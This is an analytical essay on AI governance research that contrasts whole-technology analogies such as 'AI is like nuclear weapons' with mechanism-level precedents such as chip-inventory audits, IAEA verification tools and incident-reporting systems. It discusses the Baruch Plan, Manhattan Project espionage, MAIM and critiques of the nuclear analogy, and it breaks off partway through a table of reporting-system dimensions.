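# Whole-technology analogies and mechanism-level precedents in AI governance research

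## What are the two ways of learning from past technologies?

Researchers who study how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often learn from older technologies in two ways. Some argue that AI is like nuclear weapons, and use the history of those weapons to predict what states will do with AI or to argue what they should do about it. Others make the smaller claim that inspectors could audit a data centre's stock of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, much as inspectors already audit stocks of uranium and plutonium.

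The comparison with weapons is a *whole-technology analogy*, an inference about how AI will develop or how governments should govern it, based on the history or governance of an entire technology. The comparison with audits uses a *mechanism-level precedent*, a specific institutional procedure from another field that researchers study to see what they could adopt or adapt for AI.

A policymaker learns quite different things from these comparisons. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies used for AI, uses nuclear weapons to illustrate the idea of AI as a "critical strategic asset". This framing draws attention to geopolitics, races between states and proliferation, but it leaves open which rules to write. The chip audit gives specific steps to follow. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit for chips that leave the United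 States under export controls. The company running the data centre submits an inventory with serial numbers and a map of its racks. Inspectors then visit, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, and compare them with what the company reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the controls.

### The terms

In both methods, the researcher takes a lesson from a past case, the *source case*, and applies it to another, the *target case*, which here is AI.

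A *regime* is the whole body of treaties, laws, organisations and norms that governs a technology. Political scientists often use a more abstract definition from Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, which describes a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in some area of international relations. Krasner argued that principles and norms define a regime, and that many different rules and procedures can fit the same principles and norms. It seems to follow that a researcher can study one inspection rule separately from the regime it belongs to. It also means that someone who shows that AI needs a regime like the nuclear one still has to show which procedures it should contain.

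The word "mechanism" has two meanings. An *institutional mechanism* is a set of rules, roles and procedures that performs one governance task, such as inspection, approval or reporting. A *causal mechanism* is the process by which a rule or procedure produces its effect. *Context and Causal Mechanisms in Political Analysis* (Falleti and Lynch, 2009) treats causal mechanisms as portable concepts that can apply in different settings. In one of its examples, people take the number of others doing something as a sign that it is worth doing. That process helps explain bank runs, the spread of a new drug among doctors and the growth of collective movements, although these have no institution in common.

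One institutional mechanism can also work through several causal mechanisms. Hardie (2012), writing about evidence in social policy, gives the example of CCTV cameras, which need enough police nearby to make an arrest likely. Whether a court would accept the footage matters if the cameras work by securing convictions, but it may not if they work by deterring people. Similarly, a chip audit might deter smugglers, or it might expose a diversion early enough for a government to respond. A researcher who does not know which to expect cannot know what else has to be in place for the audit to work.

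*Support factors* are conditions that must be present for a mechanism to have its effect, such as the police near the camera or a regulator's power to block sales. Falleti and Lynch argue that the outcome depends on how a causal mechanism interacts with its context, so the same mechanism can lead to different results in different places.

### Five levels of comparison

Nuclear history offers a source case at each of at least five levels.

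| Level | Nuclear example | A matching claim or question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Nuclear weapons | Rival states will race to build the most powerful AI. |
| Regime | The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the rules around it | States that give up dangerous AI should get access to its benefits. |
| Organisation | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | An international agency should oversee AI developers. |
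| Mechanism | Safeguards inspections | Inspectors should check chips against a declared list. |
| Design parameter | How quickly inspectors must detect a diversion | How many days may pass before someone notices missing chips? |

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises the bargain behind the treaty. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, the states that have them commit to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with states that comply with IAEA safeguards, which are measures for verifying that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the treaty, which contains the political and legal commitments, from the IAEA, which provides the independent verification.

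A *design parameter* is a choice that someone must make when building a mechanism, and in the nuclear case many of these choices are numbers. In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA sets the "significant quantity" of plutonium at 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which one can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates help the agency decide how often it must check.

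None of these numbers applies to chips, but the question behind them does. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage considered how long an AI developer would need to get from permitted activity to something dangerous. It might be months, or it might be hours, minutes or even seconds. Brundage wrote, "We just don't know yet." If it is minutes, inspecting every few months is the wrong approach, however well the inspectors do their work.

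Whole-technology analogies are at the top of this scale, at the levels of technology and regime, and mechanism-level precedents are at the bottom, at the levels of mechanism and design parameter. Readers can place a comparison on the scale by asking what would have to be true for its inference to hold. A comparison between AI and nuclear technology is a whole-technology analogy if the two would have to be alike in many respects at once. It is a mechanism-level precedent if a short list of stated conditions would be enough, however much the two fields differ otherwise.

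The level also affects what counts as evidence. In *From process to mechanism*, Falleti and Lynch (2008) made a similar point when criticising an article by the social scientists McAdam, Tarrow and Tilly. The article used only the labels "mechanism" and "process" for what Falleti and Lynch counted as five levels of concept (not the five in the table). They argued that each level needs its own standard of evidence and supports its own type of causal claim.

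### Hard cases at the boundary

"An IAEA for AI" names an organisation, so it falls between a whole-technology analogy and a mechanism-level precedent, and people use the phrase as either. LawAI's review warns that proposals modelled on organisations such as the IAEA or the physics laboratory CERN often bring in an unstated comparison between AI and the organisation's subject matter. A proposal for an agency can therefore repeat the weapons analogy without stating it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), for example, rates six AI governance arrangements that it describes as already in operation. One of them is the "IAEA model", but the table of cases lists the capability of the AI it governs as "N/A (analogy)".

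Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, took the other route. Critics, Krawec observed, usually reject an IAEA for AI at the level of the organisation, by pointing to general differences in the technology, in enforceability or in the role of states. Krawec took no side on that and instead assessed 24 of the agency's verification tools one at a time. Three of them received a detailed discussion, and they came out far apart:

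- A database in which analysts collect and tag public information looked highly feasible for AI, since independent researchers could build one without anybody's consent.
- Voluntary reporting came out in the middle, because it depends on companies' willingness.
- An itemised hardware inventory, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states must submit, rated low.

A verdict on "an IAEA for AI" as a whole would have hidden these differences.

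A third use, at the organisational level, is to study how organisations perform under pressure. In Lawfare, Akash Wasil examined how the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia, and concluded that anyone proposing such a body for AI must account for the difficulties these two have had. The study's relevance to AI depends less on whether AI resembles uranium than on whether powerful states would treat a new agency as they treated the old ones.

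Krawec's low rating for the inventory shows that the levels are connected. Krawec thinks the inventory would work only under a central body with the power to demand it, so a mechanism can have a support factor one level up. A new world agency is one of several candidates, but the body need not be international. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from one class of foreign data centre, and could extend the requirement to others. However, its export rules do not apply to every data centre that an international agreement might cover.

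The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is harder to classify because it is much smaller than a technology but was not a set of rules for a governance task. Its classification depends on how people use it. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI want a government-led crash programme, and they assume that a state can build AI first, quickly and under tight security. That requires AI to resemble the bomb in several ways at once, so their call is a whole-technology analogy even though its source is a single programme. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) covers 43 works. In one of them, Toby Ord asked the narrower question of how well the project kept its secrets, and found that Soviet spies had got through. Anyone who plans to protect AI research with similar security can use that answer without believing that AI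 is like a bomb.

### Five tests of a transferable finding

A *transferable finding* is a conclusion from a source case that still holds, or still guides a choice correctly, in the target case. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) explained why such findings are hard to obtain. People confuse three claims: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good study can establish that a policy worked somewhere. *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) argues that predicting whether it will work in a new place requires evidence that the policy can play the same causal role in both places and that the new place has a complete set of support factors.

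Five separate tests help in judging whether a conclusion about AI meets this standard.

1. It is specific. It names a procedure or a choice, and the effect to expect.
2. It states its conditions, including the support factors.
3. It can be wrong. Some possible observation would count against it.
4. Someone can act on it, meaning an identifiable body with the power and the means.
5. It works when acted on.

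The chip audit is specific enough, and Avellar and Grunewald identify its main condition. Inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. They do not yet have such a record for most exported chips. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show cumulative shipments rather than which chips are in a building today, and its general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs.

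The audit can also be wrong if inspectors are shown fake equipment, as a recent case suggests. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In Avellar and Grunewald's account, the scheme replaced the missing equipment with non-working replica servers that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only checked serial numbers against a list could have passed the fakes. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the machines run and to look for tampered labels. The IAEA's glossary describes the same trick with dummy fuel assemblies, and the warning applies to chips even though they have little in common with reactor fuel.

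Avellar and Grunewald name BIS, or independent auditors whom BIS would accredit, as those who could carry out the audits. This is a partial pass on who could act, because BIS is short of money and no accreditation system exists. Nobody can know whether audits would reduce smuggling until BIS or its auditors have carried out a fair number of them.

On its own, the statement "AI is like nuclear weapons" does badly on the same tests. LawAI's review says that in some sense an analogy cannot be "wrong", only more tenuous or less suitable for some purpose. But the tests apply to findings, and a researcher can draw a finding from a whole-technology analogy. For example, a forecast that the leading states will refuse to let each other inspect their data centres is fairly specific, and events could refute it. A study of one mechanism can fail the tests just as easily, for instance by recommending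 "inspections" without saying who needs which records. Warnings also count as findings. Advice against relying on quarterly visits to catch something that takes minutes would guide a choice correctly, if it really does take minutes.

Working in practice is the most demanding test, and Cartwright's main example shows how a programme can do well on other tests but fail this one. A nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu combined feeding and health measures with teaching pregnant mothers how to nourish their children. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. The Bank then funded a project on the same model in Bangladesh. The plan was specific, it had money and staff, and an evaluation could show whether it failed. Caregivers in the project areas did learn more about looking after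 children, but after six years, according to Save the Children UK, malnutrition was as common there as elsewhere. Cartwright concluded that the case for Bangladesh had rested on simple induction from the success in India, with no warrant for expecting the same result in the new place.

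## What can a comparison with a whole technology show?

Anyone who argues from nuclear weapons to AI takes a longer leap than the World Bank took from Tamil Nadu to Bangladesh. The two cases share less, and the conclusion covers more. Spelled out, the argument usually runs like this:

1. AI shares certain properties with an older technology.
2. Those properties explain how governments came to govern the older technology.
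3. Therefore AI needs similar governance, or will get it.

The conclusion that AI needs the kind of governance an earlier technology got is separate from the conclusion that AI will get it. A researcher who forecasts similar governance has to show that the same causes are at work, and one who recommends it also has to show that the old rules did more good than harm.

Most debate over these analogies is about resemblance, with supporters listing likenesses and critics listing differences, and either list could be extended indefinitely. The causal premise, that the shared properties explain the governance, gets much less attention, though it seems to fail more often. For example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946 and the Soviet Union refused, but both countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Hatz reports an explanation from Boudreaux and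 colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. The technology had changed too, because bombs had become far more powerful by then. But if the explanation is right, the danger of the technology did not produce the treaty by itself, and governments could leave an equally dangerous technology without one for decades.

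### Four technologies, four kinds of governance

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Influential people were already proposing to borrow from all four, which differ considerably from one another. The table summarizes the comparison.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
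|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement about the risks | Broad | Few foreseen at the start | Reached, then lost | Broad in 1975, weaker since |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who governed, and how | States, through treaties and controls on material | Private standards bodies, after public funding | US security agencies, through export controls | Scientists, through a voluntary pause and then guidelines |

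Nuclear governance did better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever got them, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Knowledge proved hard to contain, so governments concentrated on things they could watch, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles.

The US government paid for the early internet and in 1995 left its main network to private companies. Engineers developed the standards in open documents called Requests for Comments. Their standards body once turned down a US government request to change its protocols so that officials could lawfully access communications.

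Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary example. It was a government business until academics invented public-key cryptography in the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop public funding for such research and then invoked arms-export rules against a conference. After a public dispute, it began talking to universities, and for a time both sides accepted limited security reviews. That agreement broke down as online banking and commerce grew. The government kept classifying strong encryption as a munition while American software firms lost customers abroad, and it dropped most of the controls within a few years of a critical National Academies report in 1996. Determined foreign users had obtained strong encryption anyway. The weakened "export-grade" versions stayed in some technical standards, and researchers were still finding security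 holes linked to them in 2023.

Genetic engineering provides examples of both success and failure in scientists' attempts to restrain research. In the early 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms worried that altered microbes might cause cancer. They stopped some of their own experiments, and researchers everywhere observed the pause. In 1975, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on conditions for starting again. In 2018, despite a later call to hold off on editing human embryos, a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it.

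Vermeer offers advice for three AI scenarios. If AI poses serious risks, costs a lot to build and depends on hardware that officials can monitor, parts of the nuclear model may fit, possibly including an international agency. If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer would draw on the geneticists' example and be wary of anything like the encryption controls.

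### How the choice of comparison can settle the answer

Suppose a government must decide whether a developer may publish the weights of a capable model, the numbers that training produces. Publication would let anyone copy and run the model. Someone who starts from nuclear weapons will treat publication as proliferation and try to prevent it. Someone who starts from the internet will probably favour openness, as the signatories of a 2023 statement hosted by Mozilla did. The history of encryption suggests that a ban would hurt domestic companies without stopping the people it was aimed at. The history of genetic engineering suggests that developers should hold off until they have met and agreed on conditions. Each recommendation rests on real events, but the choice of comparison largely determines which policy a person recommends.

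These four comparisons are also only a few of the many available. Matthijs Maas's survey for LawAI covers 55 analogies and sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. A policymaker who thinks of AI as the new electricity will tend to look at industry, jobs and inequality. One who thinks of it as a product will turn to product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing the system.

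Maas also describes a lawsuit over AI image generators that became what lawyers call a battle of analogies. The artists who sued called the software a collage tool that stores compressed copies of their pictures. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The collage analogy suggests copyright infringement, while the inspector analogy suggests fair use or no copyright issue at all. The two sides could at least check what the model stores. Often there is no such technical fact to check, and Maas warns that emphasizing one analogy hides the others that were available.

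Vermeer's scenarios offer some protection, because a policymaker using them has to establish facts about AI before choosing a governance model. The choice then depends mainly on the cost of entry, the hardware and the agreement about risk, rather than on the name of the older technology.

But each scenario generalises from one or two histories, and a footnote in Vermeer's study shows how unreliable that is. Vermeer notes that the characteristics pointing to the nuclear model could also describe self-driving vehicles, which are expensive to develop, can hurt people, have military uses and are physical objects that officials can inspect. Yet hardly anyone would want a non-proliferation treaty for self-driving vehicles. So those characteristics cannot fully explain nuclear governance, and AI could have all of them without needing anything similar.

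AI can also fit two scenarios at once. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes enormous computing resources, but downloading and running a published one takes far less. Vermeer allows for this by saying that AI is not a single technology and that different governance models may suit different categories of AI, provided people can keep the categories apart. That may not be possible, because a system moves from the category that requires enormous computing resources to the one that requires far less when its developer publishes the weights.

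Vermeer ends by quoting Maas: "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

### What 43 works took from nuclear history

Hatz asked what researchers have drawn from the nuclear comparison so far. Hatz searched two databases of academic literature, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language works that paired AI with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace", then checked the reference lists of the selected works. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear field. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations for AI, and works that only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

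That left 43 works. The rules make sense for a review of lessons, but they bias the sample. A work that briefly examined nuclear history and found no useful lessons would probably have been excluded, so the review cannot show how often the comparison wastes people's time.

Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address:

- **Early development.** These studies look at the years around the first atomic bombs, when scientists and governments had to decide what to do about a technology they barely understood.
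- **Security strategy.** Here the subject is rivalry between states. Most of these authors reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, since AI is not a weapon system. Some build something new from the comparison. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of nuclear rivalry with that of a patent race, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages a competitor to deploy an immature system sooner.
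- **International institutions and agreements.** This group includes the proposals for an IAEA for AI, along with studies of arms-control treaties and of ways to verify them.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** These authors look at how governments regulate nuclear power stations. Some want AI developers to demonstrate in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold. Others study nuclear liability law, which makes operators responsible for accidents, often limits what they owe and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

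Hatz finds the studies of domestic regulation quite optimistic that lessons from nuclear technology transfer to AI. The analogy with a whole technology is also least necessary for these studies, since a rule on who pays after an accident, for example, is a mechanism-level precedent. Part of the credit Hatz gives the nuclear comparison therefore belongs to studies of single mechanisms.

Hatz mainly argues that the comparison can be useful even if the technologies are not closely alike, because it gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry between states, warnings about what will not work, and a wider range of policies to consider.

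### The Baruch Plan

The best-known warning comes from the American proposal of 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the proposal came about and why it failed. The proposal began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as the leading consultant. The committee thought inspections would not be enough, so it wanted a United Nations authority to own all uranium mining, refining and production, and to carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would gain too much if the arrangement broke down.

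Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. He removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". He also wanted the first step to be a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both at the start. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead a ban requiring states to destroy all atomic weapons within three months, which the Americans could not accept. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone took as a veto.

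In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The advice is sensible, but the Baruch Plan is weak evidence for it, because a fairer plan would probably have failed as well. Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Soviet leaders would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States as a mortal threat. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe and expected their monopoly to last for years. Stalin had fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and historians doubt that he would have agreed to any form of international control.

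Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode as a single observation in which one large shock could have changed the result, and they advise readers to study the decisions along the way more than the outcome. The dispute over the survey, for example, shows that when an agreement proceeds in stages and one side must reveal its secrets first, the other side can collect the information and walk away. That problem could also arise in an agreement on AI data centres, whether or not chips resemble uranium.

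Zaidi and Dafoe also use this history to widen the range of options. The United States formally proposed to give up its most powerful weapon, an idea that would have sounded naive a few years earlier. They name two conditions that favor such ideas: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. In 1946 the sense of crisis came from the war, which they list as one reason the period is a poor guide to AI. Another is that the destruction of Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger before negotiations started.

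### Secrecy in the bomb project

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats Soviet espionage as a warning. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's atomic research at about the time American scientists saw the same work, or perhaps a little earlier. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, later supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb. One Soviet estimate put the total material obtained at 10,000 typed pages. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough.

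Ord thinks AI developers have to work on safety while they build more powerful systems. Some people have suggested leaving safety until just before those systems reach general intelligence, but he thinks that even with the security of Los Alamos, rivals would be close behind and the leader would have almost no time to spend on it.

The history does not quite support this conclusion, though it may well be right. Even with all those pages, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* goes further and argues that spying sped up the Soviet project only slightly, since the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it. Ord cites estimates that spying saved one to two years, and gives a likely reason why the Soviet Union still finished four years behind. Scientific work made up only 8% of the Manhattan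 Project's cost, while separating uranium isotopes took about 60%, so a country that stole the ideas still had a vast industrial project to complete.

Whether AI rivals would be "only just behind" depends on how much of an AI lead consists of ideas and how much consists of chips and power stations. It also depends on what spies take. Someone who steals a trained model's weights has the finished product, so the theft is not much like stealing the plans for a bomb. Settling these questions requires facts about AI, which the history of Los Alamos can't provide. Ord seems aware of these limits, and describes the bomb's history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map.

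### Deterrence by sabotage

The main example of a borrowed concept is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed in 2025. It adapts mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares to attack because each can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. As Hatz summarises it, under MAIM rival powers could each attack the infrastructure on which the other's AI depends. That shared vulnerability might deter either from trying to dominate the other through superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence.

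MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction in name, but its logic is different. Nuclear deterrence leaves both sides armed and threatens retaliation after a state has used its weapons, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage before a state has obtained the decisive technology. For that to work, rivals must notice a bid for dominance in time, tell it apart from ordinary commercial development, and be able to stop it without starting a war. Cold War theory makes these requirements easier to state, but the Cold War is no evidence that anyone can meet them for AI, because nuclear deterrence did not depend on stopping the other side from building weapons.

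### The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology

In the AI Frontiers essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue against comparing AI with nuclear technology as a whole. They see three differences between the two.

AI and nuclear fission differ first in their generality. AI is a general-purpose technology, with many uses across the economy, whereas the most important use of fission in world politics is in weapons. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

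Horowitz and Kahn also consider AI less "excludable" than nuclear weapons, meaning it is harder to keep people from getting it. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, and smugglers have moved many to China despite export controls. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a few companies dominate the supply chain, but they expect that to be temporary. They think the controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot stop it.

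The remaining difference is strategic value. A state either has a nuclear bomb or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position. With AI, a somewhat better system gives a somewhat greater advantage. They concede that superintelligence might change this.

Horowitz and Kahn worry most that designing an IAEA for AI would take time and attention away from upgrading the institutions that already oversee loans, consumer products and weapons testing. They would rather learn from bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

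The point about generality is a strong objection to restricting AI as a whole, but the point about excludability is weaker than it looks. Horowitz and Kahn contrast copyable software with "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials", but Ord notes that low-grade uranium ore is too abundant for anyone to control in the long run. What was scarce in the 1940s was the industrial capacity to turn ore into bomb material, which seems more like a chip factory than the essay allows. Horowitz and Kahn's own recommendation also relies on comparisons, with the bodies that regulate drugs and aircraft, so it too needs an account of why those bodies work and whether the reasons hold for AI.

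### What Hatz's reply defends

Hatz answers this type of criticism in general, without discussing Horowitz and Kahn's essay. Hatz argues that critics who list differences assume the comparison is supposed to provide a template. A comparison can provide concepts, warnings and a wider range of options with less similarity than a template needs, and a difference can itself be instructive, for example if it shows that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

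This seems right for concepts, since a researcher can use the vocabulary of deterrence to describe how AI rivalry differs from it. It also seems right, within limits, for wider options. The Baruch Plan proves that a government can propose to surrender a powerful technology, though it hardly proves that a government would go through with it.

A warning is a forecast, so a researcher who wants to say what will not work has to know what caused what, just as much as one who wants to copy a treaty. "Rivals will reject a plan that locks in our lead" follows from the failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 only if the plan failed because it was unfair. Hatz's instructive differences have the same problem. Someone might argue that chip inspections will fail because chips, unlike uranium, don't give off radiation that inspectors can detect. That follows only if nuclear inspections succeed because of radiation,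 and if nothing else, such as a serial number, could do the same job for chips.

In this reply, Hatz therefore defends the comparison as a source of ideas, but not as a basis for prediction or design, and accepts that directly transferring a policy would require closer similarity. The worry about attention also remains, since a comparison can stimulate ideas that lead people in the wrong direction. Hatz answers that worry better by pointing out that policymakers already use the nuclear analogy, so somebody ought to examine it.

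### A defence and an attack from 2026

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make a stronger claim for the nuclear comparison in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They call nuclear weapons policy "a satisfactory template for AI arms control", but restrict the claim to AI that armed forces develop or use. This restriction somewhat weakens the generality objection, although the defence contractors they describe are adopting the same frontier models that civilians use.

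Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons for choosing the nuclear case. They consider the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons comparable in scale. Nuclear arms control has the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on measures they could verify. And AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence, which makes the analogy an efficient way to explain the problem. Only the first two reasons bear on whether the template fits. The third is about communication, and they acknowledge putting clarity and usefulness ahead of a precise analogy.

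Fujimoto and Benz's own examples support different forecasts for AI. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a device that told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent, because nobody can yet measure a model and show to all sides' satisfaction that it will not do something dangerous. They also discuss the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have failed for decades to agree on formal verification. They blame the number of private and public actors, the worldwide spread of research skills and the overlap between peaceful and military work, and they expect military AI to be harder still. In these respects AI is closer to biology than to missiles, and the biological comparison leads to a much more pessimistic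 forecast.

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz see this as a sign of how difficult the politics have become, and suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control. In the meantime, they recommend research on verification and measures to build confidence between states. This programme is reasonable, and it uses nuclear history only as a goal, not as a template.

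Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, attack technology analogies altogether. They describe an "analogy trap", in which policymakers fit AI into a familiar category so that existing law can handle it. Each category then brings its own style of regulation:

- People who see AI as a platform give individuals rights to information and redress, and overlook effects on public debate as a whole.
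- People who see it as a general-purpose technology regulate particular uses, by which time developers have already made the important design choices.
- People who see it as critical infrastructure want testing and certification before release, as for nuclear plants and aircraft, and assume that someone can specify the risks in advance.
- People who see it as an industrial revolution subsidise it, and neglect what it does to individuals and communities.

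Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as mixing several analogies, treating AI variously as a product, as infrastructure and as an intermediary. By their reasoning, Horowitz and Kahn's insistence that AI is a general-purpose technology would be another analogy with its own blind spots.

The catalogue of blind spots is useful, but the inference from blind spots to incoherence is less convincing. A hospital has to follow building codes, employment law and medical rules, yet people don't conclude from this that legislators lack a theory of hospitals. Overlapping rules do damage when they conflict or leave gaps, which critics need to show case by case. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves say that policymakers often borrow successfully from established frameworks.

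Their alternative is to treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, next to people, the state and enterprises, and to restrain them with checks and balances drawn from constitutional law. This compares AI with institutions instead of technologies, but it relies on the same causal premise. Checks and balances restrain ministers and companies partly because ministers can lose office and companies can lose money. It is still an open question whether anything similar would restrain an AI system, or only the company that runs it.

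## How is a single mechanism studied, and what does incident reporting show?

Researchers who study a single mechanism begin with a task that somebody has to perform, and then look for older fields that perform it. The work has five steps:

1. Name the governance task, for example finding out about dangerous events before they turn into disasters.
2. Find fields whose institutions already perform that task.
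3. Break their systems down into design parameters, such as who reports and to whom.
4. Compare the fields parameter by parameter.
5. State the conditions under which each option would suit AI.

Someone who compares AI with a whole technology chooses the field before taking any of these steps. A mechanism-level study leaves that choice open, and a field can be a good precedent for one parameter and useless for another. The fifth step is the hardest because the other four only describe what other fields do.

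### Which fields to study

There are far more possible precedents than anyone could study. The International Organization for Standardization alone maintains almost 25,000 standards. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called for short case studies of standards that could help people write safety standards for AI, and offered funding for up to 50 hours of work on each. He was looking for cases with some of these features:

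- The stakes are high, as they are for biological laboratories, nuclear plants, airlines and drugs.
- The risks are difficult to assess, so assessors need creativity as well as expertise, and auditors may have to treat the company as an adversary. Karnofsky thought finance was a promising place to look.
- The standard is more than a checklist. An AI standard might require strong safeguards if a model clearly has some dangerous property, and lighter ones if the signs are weak.
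- The purpose is public welfare that nobody measures in money.
- Companies adopted the standard voluntarily, ideally before governments turned it into law.

He asked for failures as well as successes, and gave the example of credit ratings, which were wrong about how risky some bonds were and led supposedly cautious institutions to take on too much risk. He preferred fields that resemble AI, but said that other factors could outweigh resemblance. His own first case was farm animal welfare. One reader of the call wanted harder-to-find cases in which experts had disagreed about what safety required, because AI is in that position now.

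*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) is the most thorough example of the method so far. It studies incident reporting, which means getting information about harmful or nearly harmful events to an institution that oversees the product. Wei and Heim used 11 articles on safety-critical work to list 22 candidate industries. They kept those whose reporting systems were well documented in public sources, received reports from at least two kinds of people or organisations, and did not exist mainly for emergencies. Nine US industries met these criteria: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

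These criteria make the study feasible, but they favour industries in which reporting lasted. An industry that tried incident reporting and gave up would probably have too few documents to qualify. Wei and Heim do describe one failure in their sample, a railway reporting system copied from aviation's that most railway companies never joined. The sample leaves out financial services, which Karnofsky had thought promising. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that the Basel II banking rules already treat near-miss data as an input to risk management, so the sample may be missing a useful precedent.

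### Seven dimensions

Wei and Heim then read the research on reporting in these industries and identified seven dimensions. They included a dimension only if every possible reporting system must fall somewhere on it.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone accountable for it |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
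| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How close the event came to harm | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
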